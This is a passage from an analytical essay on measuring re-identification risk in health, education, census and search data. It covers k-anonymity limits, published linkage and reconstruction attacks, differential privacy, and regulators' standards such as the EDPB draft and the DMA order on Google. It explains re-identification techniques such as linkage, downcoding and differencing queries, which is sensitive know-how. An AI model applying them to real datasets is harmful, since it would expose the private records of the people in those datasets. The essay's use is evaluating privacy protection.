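Here *f* is the size of the group in the file and *F* its size in the population. The journalist's chance is so low because the woman must be in the file, which has a probability of 11/440, and the attacker must then pick her row, which has a probability of 1/11. If every group in the hospital's file looked like this one, a marketer with a complete population register could expect to name about 45 of the 20,000 patients correctly, but would not know which 45.

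In the Canadian file, the estimated risk depended heavily on the choice of attack. Public registers could supply only age, sex and province, which form 400 groups. The file held about 240,000 records, or 0.9 per cent of the population, so each group contributed about 0.009 of a correct match, or roughly four correct matches across the whole file. El Emam, Paton and colleagues considered this marketer's attack negligible. They worried more about a neighbour who knows why someone went to hospital. Since the file was a random 10 per cent sample of hospital stays, the neighbour could not know whether that person was in it, so the researchers used 1/*F* with *F* at least 20 or 25. If the neighbour did know, a group of 20 in the population would have only about two records in the file, and the probability of a correct match would be about 0.5 instead of 0.05.

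### The 0.09 limit for clinical trial reports

Two medicines regulators, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada, set the acceptable probability of re-identification at 0.09, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020). Under its Policy 0070, the EMA publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. Companies have to anonymise these reports first because they contain medical histories and accounts of what happened to individual patients.

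Applied Clinical Trials' *Sharing Anonymized and Functionally Effective (SAFE) Data Standard* equates the 0.09 limit with groups of at least 11, since 1/11 is 0.0909, which rounds to 0.09. Read literally, the limit would require groups of 12, because 0.0909 is slightly too high. The difference doesn't matter for privacy, but the rounding shows that 0.09 came from a minimum group size and not from an estimate of how much harm is tolerable.

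EMA's *Guidance on the anonymisation of clinical reports for the purpose of publication* asks companies to identify possible adversaries and plausible attacks before they set the threshold and measure the risk against it. El Emam and Malin's eleven-step method, written for the US Institute of Medicine in 2015, follows a similar order. Health Canada began publishing reports on the same principles in 2019, and it accepts documents anonymised for the EMA. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) describe one form for both regulators. EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* records that a revision made the form mandatory for the EMA and clarified what counts as a small population.

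In practice, few companies calculated the probability. Branson and colleagues report that 61 per cent of the dossiers published under Policy 0070 by 2018 used a qualitative approach, which rates the risk as low, medium or high and so gives no figure to compare with 0.09. Only 10 per cent used a quantitative approach, and the rest needed no anonymisation. Parexel, a company that runs clinical trials, counted one quantitative case among the EMA's eleven published procedures in 2021. In its *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, the EMA reviewed the early reports and found "limited confidence" in the assumptions about thresholds, datasets and types of attack.

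### Multiplying by the chance of an attempt

A probability of 1/*k* assumes that someone attacks. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, point out that the overall risk also depends on whether anyone tries:

P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

An organisation can meet a limit by making the data coarser, which lowers the chance that a re-identification attempt succeeds, or by using contracts and secure computers to make an attempt less likely. Datavant's *A More Practical Approach to HIPAA Expert Determination* promotes these to data holders as two separate "levers".

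Suppose the hospital wants to keep the overall risk below 0.09 and must choose its minimum group size. This table gives the overall risk to a patient in one of the smallest groups if the attacker knows that the patient is in the file.

| Smallest group | Attempt certain | Attempt 40% likely | Attempt 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 patients | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| 5 patients | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
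| 1 patient | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

If the hospital publishes the file and assumes that someone will attack it, even groups of 11 meet the limit only after rounding. If it sends the file to a laboratory and puts the chance of an attempt at 40 per cent, groups of five are enough. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, it could send a file in which every patient is unique and still report a risk of 0.05, well within the limit.

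The attempt rate can matter more than anything the hospital does to the data, and it is the harder number to justify. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that successful attackers with bad motives seldom publish their results. They also mention the common assumption that a low chance of success discourages attempts. That is plausible for a fraudster who pays for each try, but less so for an estranged partner, and it weakens as AI agents make attempts cheaper. The formula also misses accidental recognition, such as a laboratory technician noticing a cousin's record, unless the hospital counts it as an attempt.

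The product also does not show how the harm would be distributed. With groups of five and a 5 per cent chance of an attempt, the expected number of correct matches among the 20,000 patients is 200. But the likely outcomes are zero, if nobody attacks, or about 4,000, if someone who knows who the patients are attacks the whole file. A custodian who would never accept 4,000 correct matches should not be much reassured by an average of 200.

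### Tests on data that met the standard

De-identification practitioners usually respond to reports of successful attacks by saying that the data was badly prepared. El Emam and colleagues reviewed fourteen attacks published up to 2010. On average, the attackers re-identified 26 per cent of the records, or 34 per cent in health data, although the confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74 per cent. But in twelve of the fourteen cases, nobody had prepared the data according to an existing standard. Sweeney, for instance, identified the governor of Massachusetts in the 1990s using a full date of birth and a five-digit ZIP code, neither of which Safe Harbor allows.

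The review found only one attack on health data that met a HIPAA standard, a test by Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky for HHS. According to NIST, the researchers had 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system and a marketing list of 30,000 people, which they estimated covered about 5,000 of the patients. They compared age, sex and three-digit ZIP code. On these fields, 216 hospital records and 84 marketing records were unique, and 20 matched across the two sets. When the researchers checked last names, addresses and telephone numbers, only two of the 20 matches were correct.

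Two correct matches in 15,000 is 0.013 per cent, the figure practitioners usually quote, or 0.04 per cent of the patients whom the list could have identified. Both rates are low, but the test allowed the attacker only three attributes, and other researchers achieved much higher rates with more. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched names in newspaper stories to statewide hospital data. After redaction to the Safe Harbor standard, 3.2 per cent of the names in Maine and 10.6 per cent in Vermont still matched exactly one hospitalisation. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, researchers used housing characteristics from an environmental health study to correctly name 8 of 32 participants in one California community. These groups are small or selected, since most patients never appear in a newspaper, so the rates do not apply to a whole hospital file.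 They do show that the 0.013 per cent figure applies to an attacker with three attributes, not to Safe Harbor data in general.

Branson and colleagues ran the corresponding test for the 0.09 limit. They used a report on a trial of an eye drop for people with diabetes having cataract surgery. A team from Privacy Analytics, a Canadian company, made the data coarser until the upper confidence limit of the estimated risk was no higher than 0.09. A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 American participants. Its investigators searched death records, social media and voter lists, considered hospital discharge data, and made freedom of information requests. They found six possible matches, four through death records and two through social media, and rated their confidence in each as low. Nobody verified the matches, because the drug company did not know the patients' names.

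The result is good for the patients in this report, but it is weaker evidence for the limit. At a risk of 0.09 for each person, an attacker could identify 45 of the 500, so finding at most six suggests that the report was safer than the limit required or that the attackers did not try hard enough. Branson and colleagues report 24.2 hours of effort for each possible match, or about 145 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes for each of the 500 targets, whereas the UK statistics office advises intruders to spend a few hours on a record. The investigators also bought no commercial data, and their work predates AI agents. El Emam, an author of the study, founded Privacy Analytics, as he, Jonker and colleagues had disclosed in *Correction* in 2015.

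Another argument from practitioners, which Barth-Jones (2020) stresses in *Informing the Public*, is that exact matching can identify a record for certain only if it is unique in the population as well as in the file. A 42-year-old man may be the only one in a hospital's data while a hundred others live nearby. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues tried to address this with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the data covers only part of the population. Their best-known result, which Evans repeats in *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans correctly in any dataset. This largely answers the objection for very detailed files, but it is an estimate of uniqueness, and an attacker would still need a source that lists all 15 attributes next to a name. A k-anonymous file would also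 blur many of those attributes.

Deven McGraw, then a senior HHS privacy official, told Health Data Management that critics who object to any remaining risk misunderstand the purpose of de-identification (*Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*). That is a fair answer to a demand for zero risk, but it does not help to decide whether Vermont's 10.6 per cent is "very small".

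### Attacks on k-anonymity itself

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, set out to find a failure of deidentification that practitioners could not blame on poor preparation of the data. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students from their online course platform, edX. The universities chose groups of five to comply with FERPA, the US law on student records. Harvard professors with privacy expertise oversaw the work, and the universities' lawyers guided it.

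The edX team accepted that several sets of attributes might each be public, but it applied k-anonymity to each set separately. For each of 16 courses, one set contained a student's gender, year of birth, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. Another set was the list of courses that each student took. When Cohen combined all of these, 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, were unique. Many students had never stated their age or gender, which could mislead an attacker, but 9,125 remained unique whatever the missing values were.

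Cohen then took the role of a prospective employer. People list their course certificates on LinkedIn, where a month's recruiter subscription cost $119.95. Cohen searched there for 135 students who were unique by their certificates and at most one demographic detail, and found three. Each had also failed to complete a course, which their profiles did not mention. Cohen was 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches but could not confirm them because an ethics board had forbidden contact with the students. Barth-Jones's objection about uniqueness is weak here. The edX team had withheld about a fifth of all students from the file, but Cohen estimated at most a 1 per cent chance that one of them was the true match.

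Three out of 135 is 2 per cent, far below the usual limits, and a practitioner could add that Cohen had picked promising targets. But the groups of five did not protect the other 132, who were also unique. Cohen found no LinkedIn profile that fitted them. The claim that the data were poorly prepared is also hard to defend. According to Cohen, the edX team arguably met even HIPAA's expert standard, except that it described the risk as "low" instead of "very small".

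Cohen's other attack does not use LinkedIn. Hiding values makes a file less useful, so a good anonymiser hides no more than it must. Cohen calls the output minimal if nobody could make any of it more precise without breaking k-anonymity. Minimal output leaks information about the hidden values. Suppose a file with *k* = 2 records only whether people are old and whether they are rich, and exactly two rows show an old person with the wealth hidden. If both people were rich, or neither was, the anonymiser could have published their wealth and the two rows would still have matched. So exactly one of them is rich.

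Cohen calls this kind of recovery downcoding and proved that, for data with many attributes and a suitable structure, an attacker can recover more precise values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. The probability of failure is negligible in the cryptographic sense. The attacker must know roughly how the data is distributed, but needs no outside facts about any individual. The attack works even if the expert treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, which practitioners had relied on to answer the criticism that nobody can predict what an attacker knows.

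The proof is less of a threat to an ordinary hospital file than the edX attack. Cohen designed the data and the rules for making it coarser, tested no software, and knew of no free package that guarantees minimal output. But downcoding refutes the idea that a large enough *k* protects all data. An expert who relies on groups of 11 is also making an assumption about the shape of the data that the calculation of 1/11 does not include.

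### What the number leaves out

The calculation in the edX case, like every calculation of this kind, depended on a judgement about which attributes an attacker could combine. That judgement can be wrong even about medical measurements that seem useless for identification. NIST cites a study of 61,280 patients by Ravi Atreya and colleagues, in which four consecutive results of one common blood test distinguished 98.8 per cent of the people tested. Anyone who found a named laboratory report in the rubbish could use it to look up the rest of that patient's record. If the expert had not listed blood tests as quasi-identifiers, the file could satisfy *k* = 11 and still give those patients no protection against such a person.

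The probability of 1/11 also assumes that the attacker guesses only once. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) added a "highly motivated adversary" who tries to verify every candidate. If 11 people fit a record and the attacker can check them all, the probability of success approaches 1. Thees and colleagues paid $2.24 per attempt for their AI agents. At that price, eleven checks would cost about $25, though checking a diagnosis may well be harder than finding a name.

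An attacker can sometimes learn something sensitive about a person without working out which record is theirs. If all 11 women in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a particular woman is in the group knows her diagnosis. El Emam, Paton and colleagues left this risk out of their Canadian calculation because the known attacks had all involved linking a name to a record. Refinements of k-anonymity such as *l*-diversity require a variety of sensitive values within each group.

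Having several diagnoses in each group does not protect patients much once the hospital publishes a second table. Suppose a neighbour knows that a woman is in both the January and June tables, and each table places her in a group of 11 with several diagnoses. If asthma is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, the neighbour learns that she has asthma. Each table meets the limit, but there is no rule for combining the two figures of 1/11. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what is published, has a rule for combining the limits of separate publications. HHS lets an expert approve two versions of one file, such as one with detailed locations and one with detailed ages, if the expert determines that nobody could merge them to identify a patient. This is harder to establish when someone else publishes the second source. *Data privacy protection in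 scientific publications* describes a pharmaceutical company's review of its own journal articles, in which the company found several cases where an article and a published clinical report together made a participant easier to identify.

The 0.09 limit can apply to the average risk or to each patient's risk. The average can be low even when some patients are certain to be identified, as in the hospital's case. Even a limit for each person may have exceptions. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes the release of insurance claims from 113,000 patients for a public competition. The limit was 0.05, but about 0.8 per cent of the patients, some 900 people, remained above it. The 0.09 limit is also far looser than the limit of 1 in 1,000 for each patient in the hospital's attacker model. Against an attacker who knows who is in the file and is certain to try, the hospital's limit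 would require groups of 1,000.

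## Mathematical definitions built to match privacy law

A limit such as 0.09 depends on an expert's guess about which attributes an attacker knows. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid that guess by turning the legal standard into a mathematical definition, then proving that a technique meets or fails it whatever the attacker knows or does within the terms of the definition. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, calls the results "legal theorems". Lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, include a step for checking that the mathematical model agrees with the legal analysis. A proof cannot replace this check because it requires legal judgement.

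### Singling out as a mathematical attack

In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) began with singling out, the one method of identification that Recital 26 names. Their attacker sees what an organisation publishes and then produces a predicate, a yes-or-no test on one person's record, such as "born on 15 March". The predicate isolates someone if exactly one record in the original dataset passes. Its weight is the probability that a random member of the population would pass. The attacker does not have to find a name, because EU regulators had already accepted that a few time-stamped locations can single someone out without one.

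No technique can prevent isolation completely, because an attacker can achieve it without seeing any data. Suppose the dataset contains *n* people drawn independently, and the predicate has weight *w*. A given person is the only match if that person passes and the other *n* − 1 fail, which has probability *w*(1 − *w*)^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* people could be that person, so

P(isolation) = *n* · *w* · (1 − *w*)^(*n*−1)

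The chance of isolating someone is largest when *w* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1). This is close to 1/e, or 37 per cent, unless *n* is very small. In a group of 365 randomly chosen Americans, "born on 15 March" isolates someone about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody loses any privacy, since some 900,000 other Americans share the birthday.

Cohen and Nissim make the tolerated success rate depend on the predicate's weight. They point out that if any rate up to 37 per cent were allowed, an organisation could publish one person's complete record a fifth of the time and still pass. Among the hospital's 20,000 patients, a blind guess with a weight of one in a billion isolates someone with a probability of only 0.00002. An attacker who succeeds with such a predicate 10 per cent of the time must have learned something from the published data. The predicate will probably fit nobody else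 in the country either, so it comes much closer to identifying a person. A technique is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can use its output to produce a predicate of negligible weight that isolates a record with more than negligible probability. "Negligible" has its cryptographic meaning, with *n* as the number of records.

K-anonymity does not meet this definition. Suppose the hospital publishes a group of 11 patients who share the same coarse values in many columns. The group's description may already be so specific that its weight is tiny. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that about one record in 11 would meet, such as that a number calculated from the full record leaves a certain remainder when divided by 11. Together, the description and the condition form a predicate that isolates one of the 11 patients with probability (10/11)^10, or 39 per cent. The attack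 requires varied data and an anonymiser that keeps its descriptions specific, as most do to keep the data useful. It also works against *l*-diversity and a related refinement, *t*-closeness.

This contradicted 2014 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, which had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not". One could argue that the Working Party's conclusion about k-anonymity shows what it meant by singling out. Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party offered no mathematical analysis, and that defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides has already harmed privacy law. Altman, Cohen and Nissim (2021) presented the same challenge in a law journal.

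A hospital's lawyer could raise two stronger objections. First, the attacker in the example is wrong 61 per cent of the time and may be unable to tell when, and the EDPB disregards such guesses. Second, the theorem concerns techniques, whereas the law judges particular files. Cohen states the legal claim in terms of a technique that anonymises any data it receives. The proof therefore disproves the general claim that k-anonymity prevents singling out, but a particular k-anonymous file may still be anonymous in law.

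A weakness of the definition is that one exact count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, is secure, but a series of exact counts may not be. An attacker can ask how many patients meet a condition with a weight of 1/20,000. If the answer is one, the attacker can ask how many patients meet that condition and have diabetes, then how many meet it and smoke, and each answer reveals another fact about the same patient. Suppressing small counts does not stop this, because the attacker can ask how many patients either meet the condition or were born on an even-numbered day, then subtract the number born on even-numbered days. This works whenever the patient was born on an odd-numbered day. Cohen and Nissim consider it essential that separate releases remain safe in combination, so they offer their definition as a necessary but not sufficient condition for anonymity.

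### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does control what happens when releases are combined. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*)

Many systems use a looser version that adds a very small constant, δ, to the right-hand side. To publish the number of patients with diabetes, the hospital could add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. One patient changes the true count by at most one, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. The published count is wrong by one patient on average if ε is 1, and by 100 if ε is 0.01. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so two releases with an ε of 0.5 together meet the guarantee for an ε of 1.

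Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out, in which an attacker finds a very rare predicate that matches exactly one record in the dataset. Such a predicate matches a much larger share of the dataset than of the population, and differential privacy limits the attacker's chance of finding one to about e^ε times that of a blind guess.

For the hospital's 20,000 patients and a weight of one in a billion, this raises the blind guess's 0.002 per cent chance of success to at most about 0.005 per cent if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 6 per cent, and if ε is 11, it is over 100 per cent and rules nothing out. The theorem covers all three cases because a negligible function multiplied by any constant is still negligible. A hospital that cites the theorem without giving its ε therefore says very little about the risk to its own file.

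### The student-records game

Meeting a necessary condition does not make a technique lawful. Failure against a weak attacker is enough to show that a technique does not comply, and Cohen and Nissim's attacker knows nothing about the individuals in the dataset beyond the published output. Showing that a technique does comply requires an attacker at least as strong as any a court might demand. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) attempted to show compliance with FERPA, the US law on student records, this way in *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*.

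FERPA's regulations restrict the release of information that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" who lacks "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances" identify a student "with reasonable certainty". Schools may publish "directory information", such as names. Nissim and colleagues generally chose the reading that helped the attacker wherever the wording was vague.

| Question the law leaves open | Answer in the model |
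|---|---|
| How skilled is the "reasonable person"? | Unlimited skill and computing power, and any method, including ones not yet invented |
| Does anyone want to attack? | Always |
| What does the attacker already know? | Accurate odds for every student's private attributes, which the attacker chooses |
| What is directory information? | Whatever the attacker wants it to be |
| What counts as learning private information? | Correctly guessing any fact derived from it, such as "failed" when the score was 54 |

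In the game, the attacker makes these choices and names one student as the target. The game then draws each student's private record at random according to the attacker's odds, runs the school's computation on the records and shows the attacker the result. The attacker wins by guessing the chosen fact about the target. Some guesses succeed by luck, so the model compares this attacker with one who has the same beliefs but never sees the result. The computation preserves privacy if seeing the result multiplies the chance of winning by at most a factor close to one. With a factor of 1.1, an attacker who had a 60 per cent chance of correctly guessing that a student failed without seeing the result could reach at most 66 per cent after seeing it.

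Every differentially private computation passes. If the school replaced the target's record with a fresh random draw before running the computation, the result would contain no information about the target and would not help the attacker. Replacing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so seeing the real result can increase the attacker's chance of success by at most that factor.

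An ordinary table of exact test results can fail to meet the model's definition of privacy. In one of the paper's examples, a school reports that one of its ten English-language learners scored "proficient" and the other nine scored lower. Monifa, the proficient student, can tell from the table that her friend Farid, another of the ten, scored lower. FERPA already prohibits this table, so the model matches the law in this case.

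The conservative choices reduce accuracy. A factor of 1.1 corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.1, and a count with that guarantee is wrong by about ten students on average, which is the size of Monifa's whole group. A less demanding reading of FERPA might allow a much more accurate table, and Nissim and colleagues do not claim that the law requires differential privacy. A school that follows them has a strong defence if accused of breaking the law, but may withhold statistics it could lawfully have published.

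The model is less cautious in a few respects. It treats students as independent of one another, although if one identical twin has a learning disability, the other is more likely to have one. The main version also allows only one release and requires the attacker to choose the target beforehand, though an appendix sketches extensions. More importantly, Nissim and colleagues leave the choice of factor for later work. They compare setting epsilon to quantifying the phrase "very small", and propose starting from a value that reflects the intent behind current best practice and adjusting it with experience.

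### What epsilon means for an attacker's beliefs

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain person is in a dataset of patients with a rare disease. The odds are 1 to 99. If the method is differentially private for datasets with and without that person, its output can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. With an initial probability *p*, the attacker's belief can therefore rise to at most

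e^ε · *p* / (1 − *p* + e^ε · *p*)

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a person is in the data. At an epsilon of 1, the attacker will still think the person is almost certainly not in it, but at an epsilon of 8, the likelihood could rise to 97 per cent. Both systems are differentially private and satisfy the theorem about singling out, yet it is hard to see how a likelihood that could rise that far would be "insignificant" without further evidence. Epsilon replaces a vague phrase with a precise scale, but someone still has to decide which value the law requires.

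These figures are upper limits, even for an attacker who already knows every other record, and most attackers will not reach them. If epsilon is large, the definition alone does not rule out a successful attack, so the organisation needs another reason to think an attack would fail.

Organisations use widely different values of epsilon, and those values cover different things. Apple has used an epsilon of 4 for a daily report on the emoji a person types. Google's mobility reports during the Covid-19 pandemic used 2.64 for each person per day, which adds up to about 79 over a month for someone who contributes every day. These values cannot be meaningfully compared unless each organisation says whether its epsilon covers one report, one day or everything it holds about a person.

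NIST says it developed its guidelines because a software vendor may promise that differential privacy makes re-identification "impossible", and the buyer has no standard for judging the claim. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), helps buyers ask what a guarantee covers but does not prescribe an epsilon for legal compliance.

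### The dispute over the US census

The largest test of these ideas came from Title 13 of the US Code, a law with very little detail. It prohibits the Census Bureau from making "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. According to Nissim and colleagues, the Bureau leaves much of the interpretation to the technical experts on its internal Disclosure Review Board.

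The 2010 census shows the danger of publishing exact counts on a national scale. The Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping some households between areas, and its staff later tested that protection by attacking the tables. They treated each published total as an equation and looked for a set of individual records that would reproduce all the totals in each census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported in a 2021 court declaration that the staff had reconstructed a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million residents. Of these records, 46 per cent matched a confidential record exactly, and 71 per cent matched if age could be wrong by a year.

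The staff then linked the reconstructed records to commercial data that included names. This produced 138 million proposed identifications, of which 52 million were correct, equal to 17 per cent of the population. With names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own, an attacker could have identified 179 million people.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, keeping each state's total population exact and adding noise to the figures for smaller areas. The data for redrawing electoral districts had a total epsilon of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people. By the formula above, an epsilon of 17.14 would let an attacker's confidence in a guess rise from 1 per cent to more than 99.999 per cent. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies a finer analysis to the Bureau's settings and rejects the "common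 mistaken belief" that one number has to summarise the whole guarantee, since different inferences can have different limits. The point is fair, but it means that the headline epsilon alone cannot show that the Bureau complied with Title 13.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. They filled each block with imaginary people of random age and sex, and gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity. About 41 per cent of these people matched a real resident, compared with the Bureau's 46 per cent. Cohen and Nissim make the same point with their 37 per cent, that a success rate means little until one subtracts the success rate of blind guessing. Ruggles had also argued that Title 13 protects respondents' identities but does not prohibit every inference about their characteristics.

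Abowd and colleagues answered in 2023 with a better experiment. They showed that an attacker with only the published tables could verify that the reconstruction was perfect in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, if ages were grouped as in the block tables. They then examined 3.4 million people in such blocks who were unique in their block by age and sex and did not have its most common race and ethnicity. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity is always wrong for these people, but the reconstruction gave theirs with 95 per cent accuracy.

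This largely answers the objection about chance. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the overall match rate exaggerated the risk for people who resemble their neighbours, but the old tables did expose many people who differ from them. The 2023 experiment does not settle how much noise Title 13 requires, because many values of epsilon are compatible with its finding that exact tables leak too much.

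Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that the Census Bureau's noise would give it inaccurate figures for drawing districts. That June, three federal judges refused to block the method, largely because the Bureau had not yet released the data and any harm was still speculative. They did not decide whether Title 13 required differential privacy.

The government has since abandoned the method. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that a new order bans the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. As things stand, this rules out the 2020 method for the 2030 census. Title 13 still requires confidentiality, so the Bureau has to protect it by other means, such as publishing less. Bureau officials have conceded that some data will become impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions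 About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns of losses in the American Community Survey, which health policy researchers rely on. The order reversed the Bureau's translation of Title 13 into a mathematical definition without showing that the reconstruction attack was wrong.

### How far the law has adopted the proofs

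No court is known to have held that such a proof satisfies a privacy statute. The most prominent official endorsement of differential privacy was the Census Bureau's decision to use it for the 2020 census, and that came from the agency that had to comply with privacy law, not from a court or an outside regulator.

The EDPB's draft of July 2026 uses similar ideas but different tests. Data counts as anonymous if it passes all three criteria, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference, and needs further analysis if it fails any of them. The first criterion asks whether the published data contains a unique combination of values belonging to one person, so a file that is k-anonymous across all its columns passes automatically. The same file can fail Cohen and Nissim's test because they apply their predicates to the original records. The EDPB's framework could therefore catch their attack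 only through the other two criteria.

No Inference, which disregards conclusions drawn from general knowledge, is much closer to differential privacy. If a survey finds that green is a popular colour, anyone may guess that Connor likes green, but the finding does not become Connor's personal data. Differential privacy likewise permits conclusions that would be almost equally likely without Connor's answer. Under the draft, merely learning that someone was in a dataset can also be an inference about that person, and the epsilons in the table limit how strongly an attacker can believe that someone was in it.

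The draft's comparison of releases made with and without a person's record also resembles differential privacy. The test, given in a footnote, is whether an inference about a man named John Smith "works in the same way" for both releases. This tests one inference from one dataset, while differential privacy limits every inference from every possible dataset. A hospital could therefore pass the EDPB's comparison for the attacks it considered and still be vulnerable to one it missed.

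The comparison also sets no epsilon. Taken literally, "in the same way" would mean an epsilon of zero, so the release could not depend on anyone's data. Under another footnote, only a "significantly different" belief "on which an action could turn" would count. That would make the limit depend on what the attacker might do. An insurer might raise a premium at a 10 per cent chance of illness, while a newspaper might want near certainty before printing a name. If both start from an estimate of 1 per cent, an epsilon of 2 would keep them below their thresholds, but an epsilon of 4 could take the insurer's estimate well past 10 per cent.

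## The European Commission's order on Google search data and the dispute over its red team

Eight days after the EDPB opened its draft to consultation, the European Commission finished turning the legal standard into a far more detailed attacker model for a single dataset. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for, see and click on. Any personal data in it "shall be anonymised". Recital 61, which Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) quotes, adds that Google should protect its users "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data", but the Act does not specify how to do both.

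The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026, in case DMA.100209, runs to more than 300 pages. *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a close reading of the decision in the trade publication PPC Land, covers the thresholds and the arguments on each side. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy specialist who blogs as Ted, explains the design of the measures in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. The Commission paid him to help design and test them. It did not pay for the blog post but checked it for accuracy.

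### Counting whole queries or counting their parts

Google first offered rivals a dataset in March 2024. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. It gave figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. If fewer had, Google stopped separating the figures by device, then by country, and omitted them if the count was still below five. PPC Land reports that these rules removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries and 30 to 40 per cent of total query volume. Only one company took a licence, and it had acquired just a small sample by the time of the decision.

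Rivals most needed the queries that Google removed. As Desfontaines explains, any search engine can answer "capital of switzerland", but 15 per cent of the queries Google sees each day are new, and a small competitor has little data to learn what people mean by them. Over 13 months, 80 to 90 per cent of queries come from only one user each, so a rule that requires 30 people to type the same text will delete most queries.

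The Commission kept the idea of counting users but applied it to the parts of a query. Google must first remove account names, IP addresses and device identifiers, and reduce exact times to the day. It then splits each person's searches into separate records and shuffles them with everyone else's.

Next, Google splits each query into terms. Detection software picks out full names, addresses, phone numbers and bank details, and the rest is split into single words. Google keeps a record only if every term is on an allow list of terms that more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) used within 13 months. This rule removes parcel numbers, passwords and most private addresses, along with many harmless typing errors. It keeps a query such as "bus from dundrum to red cow", which few people type in exactly that form, because all its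 words are common. Google must also delete queries that are longer than 95 per cent of unique queries in the same language. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.

Google then replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users in that day's data must share the same region, language and type of device, which is k-anonymity with a *k* of 1,000. If there are too few, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the record. Finally, Google may link up to three successive queries into a session only if the user clicked on a suggested query or typed a new one that contained the old one.

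| Rule | What Google counts | Minimum users | Unique queries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's, 2024 | People who typed the identical query | 30 | 90–100% |
| The order's allow list | People who used each term in the query | More than 50 | 10–20% |
| The order's length limit | Characters in the query | None | About 5%, some of them already removed |
| The order's groups | People with the same region, language and device type | 1,000 | Probably few |

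The last entry is inferred from the group sizes. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts 95 per cent of users in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000.

Suppose a woman in Leuven uses her phone to search for "hiv clinic", then "hiv clinic leuven", then a parcel number and her own name. The data Google shares would leave out the parcel number, and also her name unless more than 50 people have searched for it. It would keep the two clinic searches together as a short session. An acquaintance who works for a rival search engine could see that somebody in her region, with her language and type of device, looked for an HIV clinic that day, but at least 1,000 people would fit that description.

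The protection is weaker if the query contains identifying clues, because the group of 1,000 shares only a region, a language and a device type. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that common words can identify someone in combination. The Commission replied that its threshold also covers names and addresses, and that the other steps add protection. That does not really answer the objection, since "headteacher" and the name of a village could both be on the allow list and together identify someone. The list also keeps a term for five years, so the name of someone who was briefly in the local news could remain on it long after people stopped searching for it.

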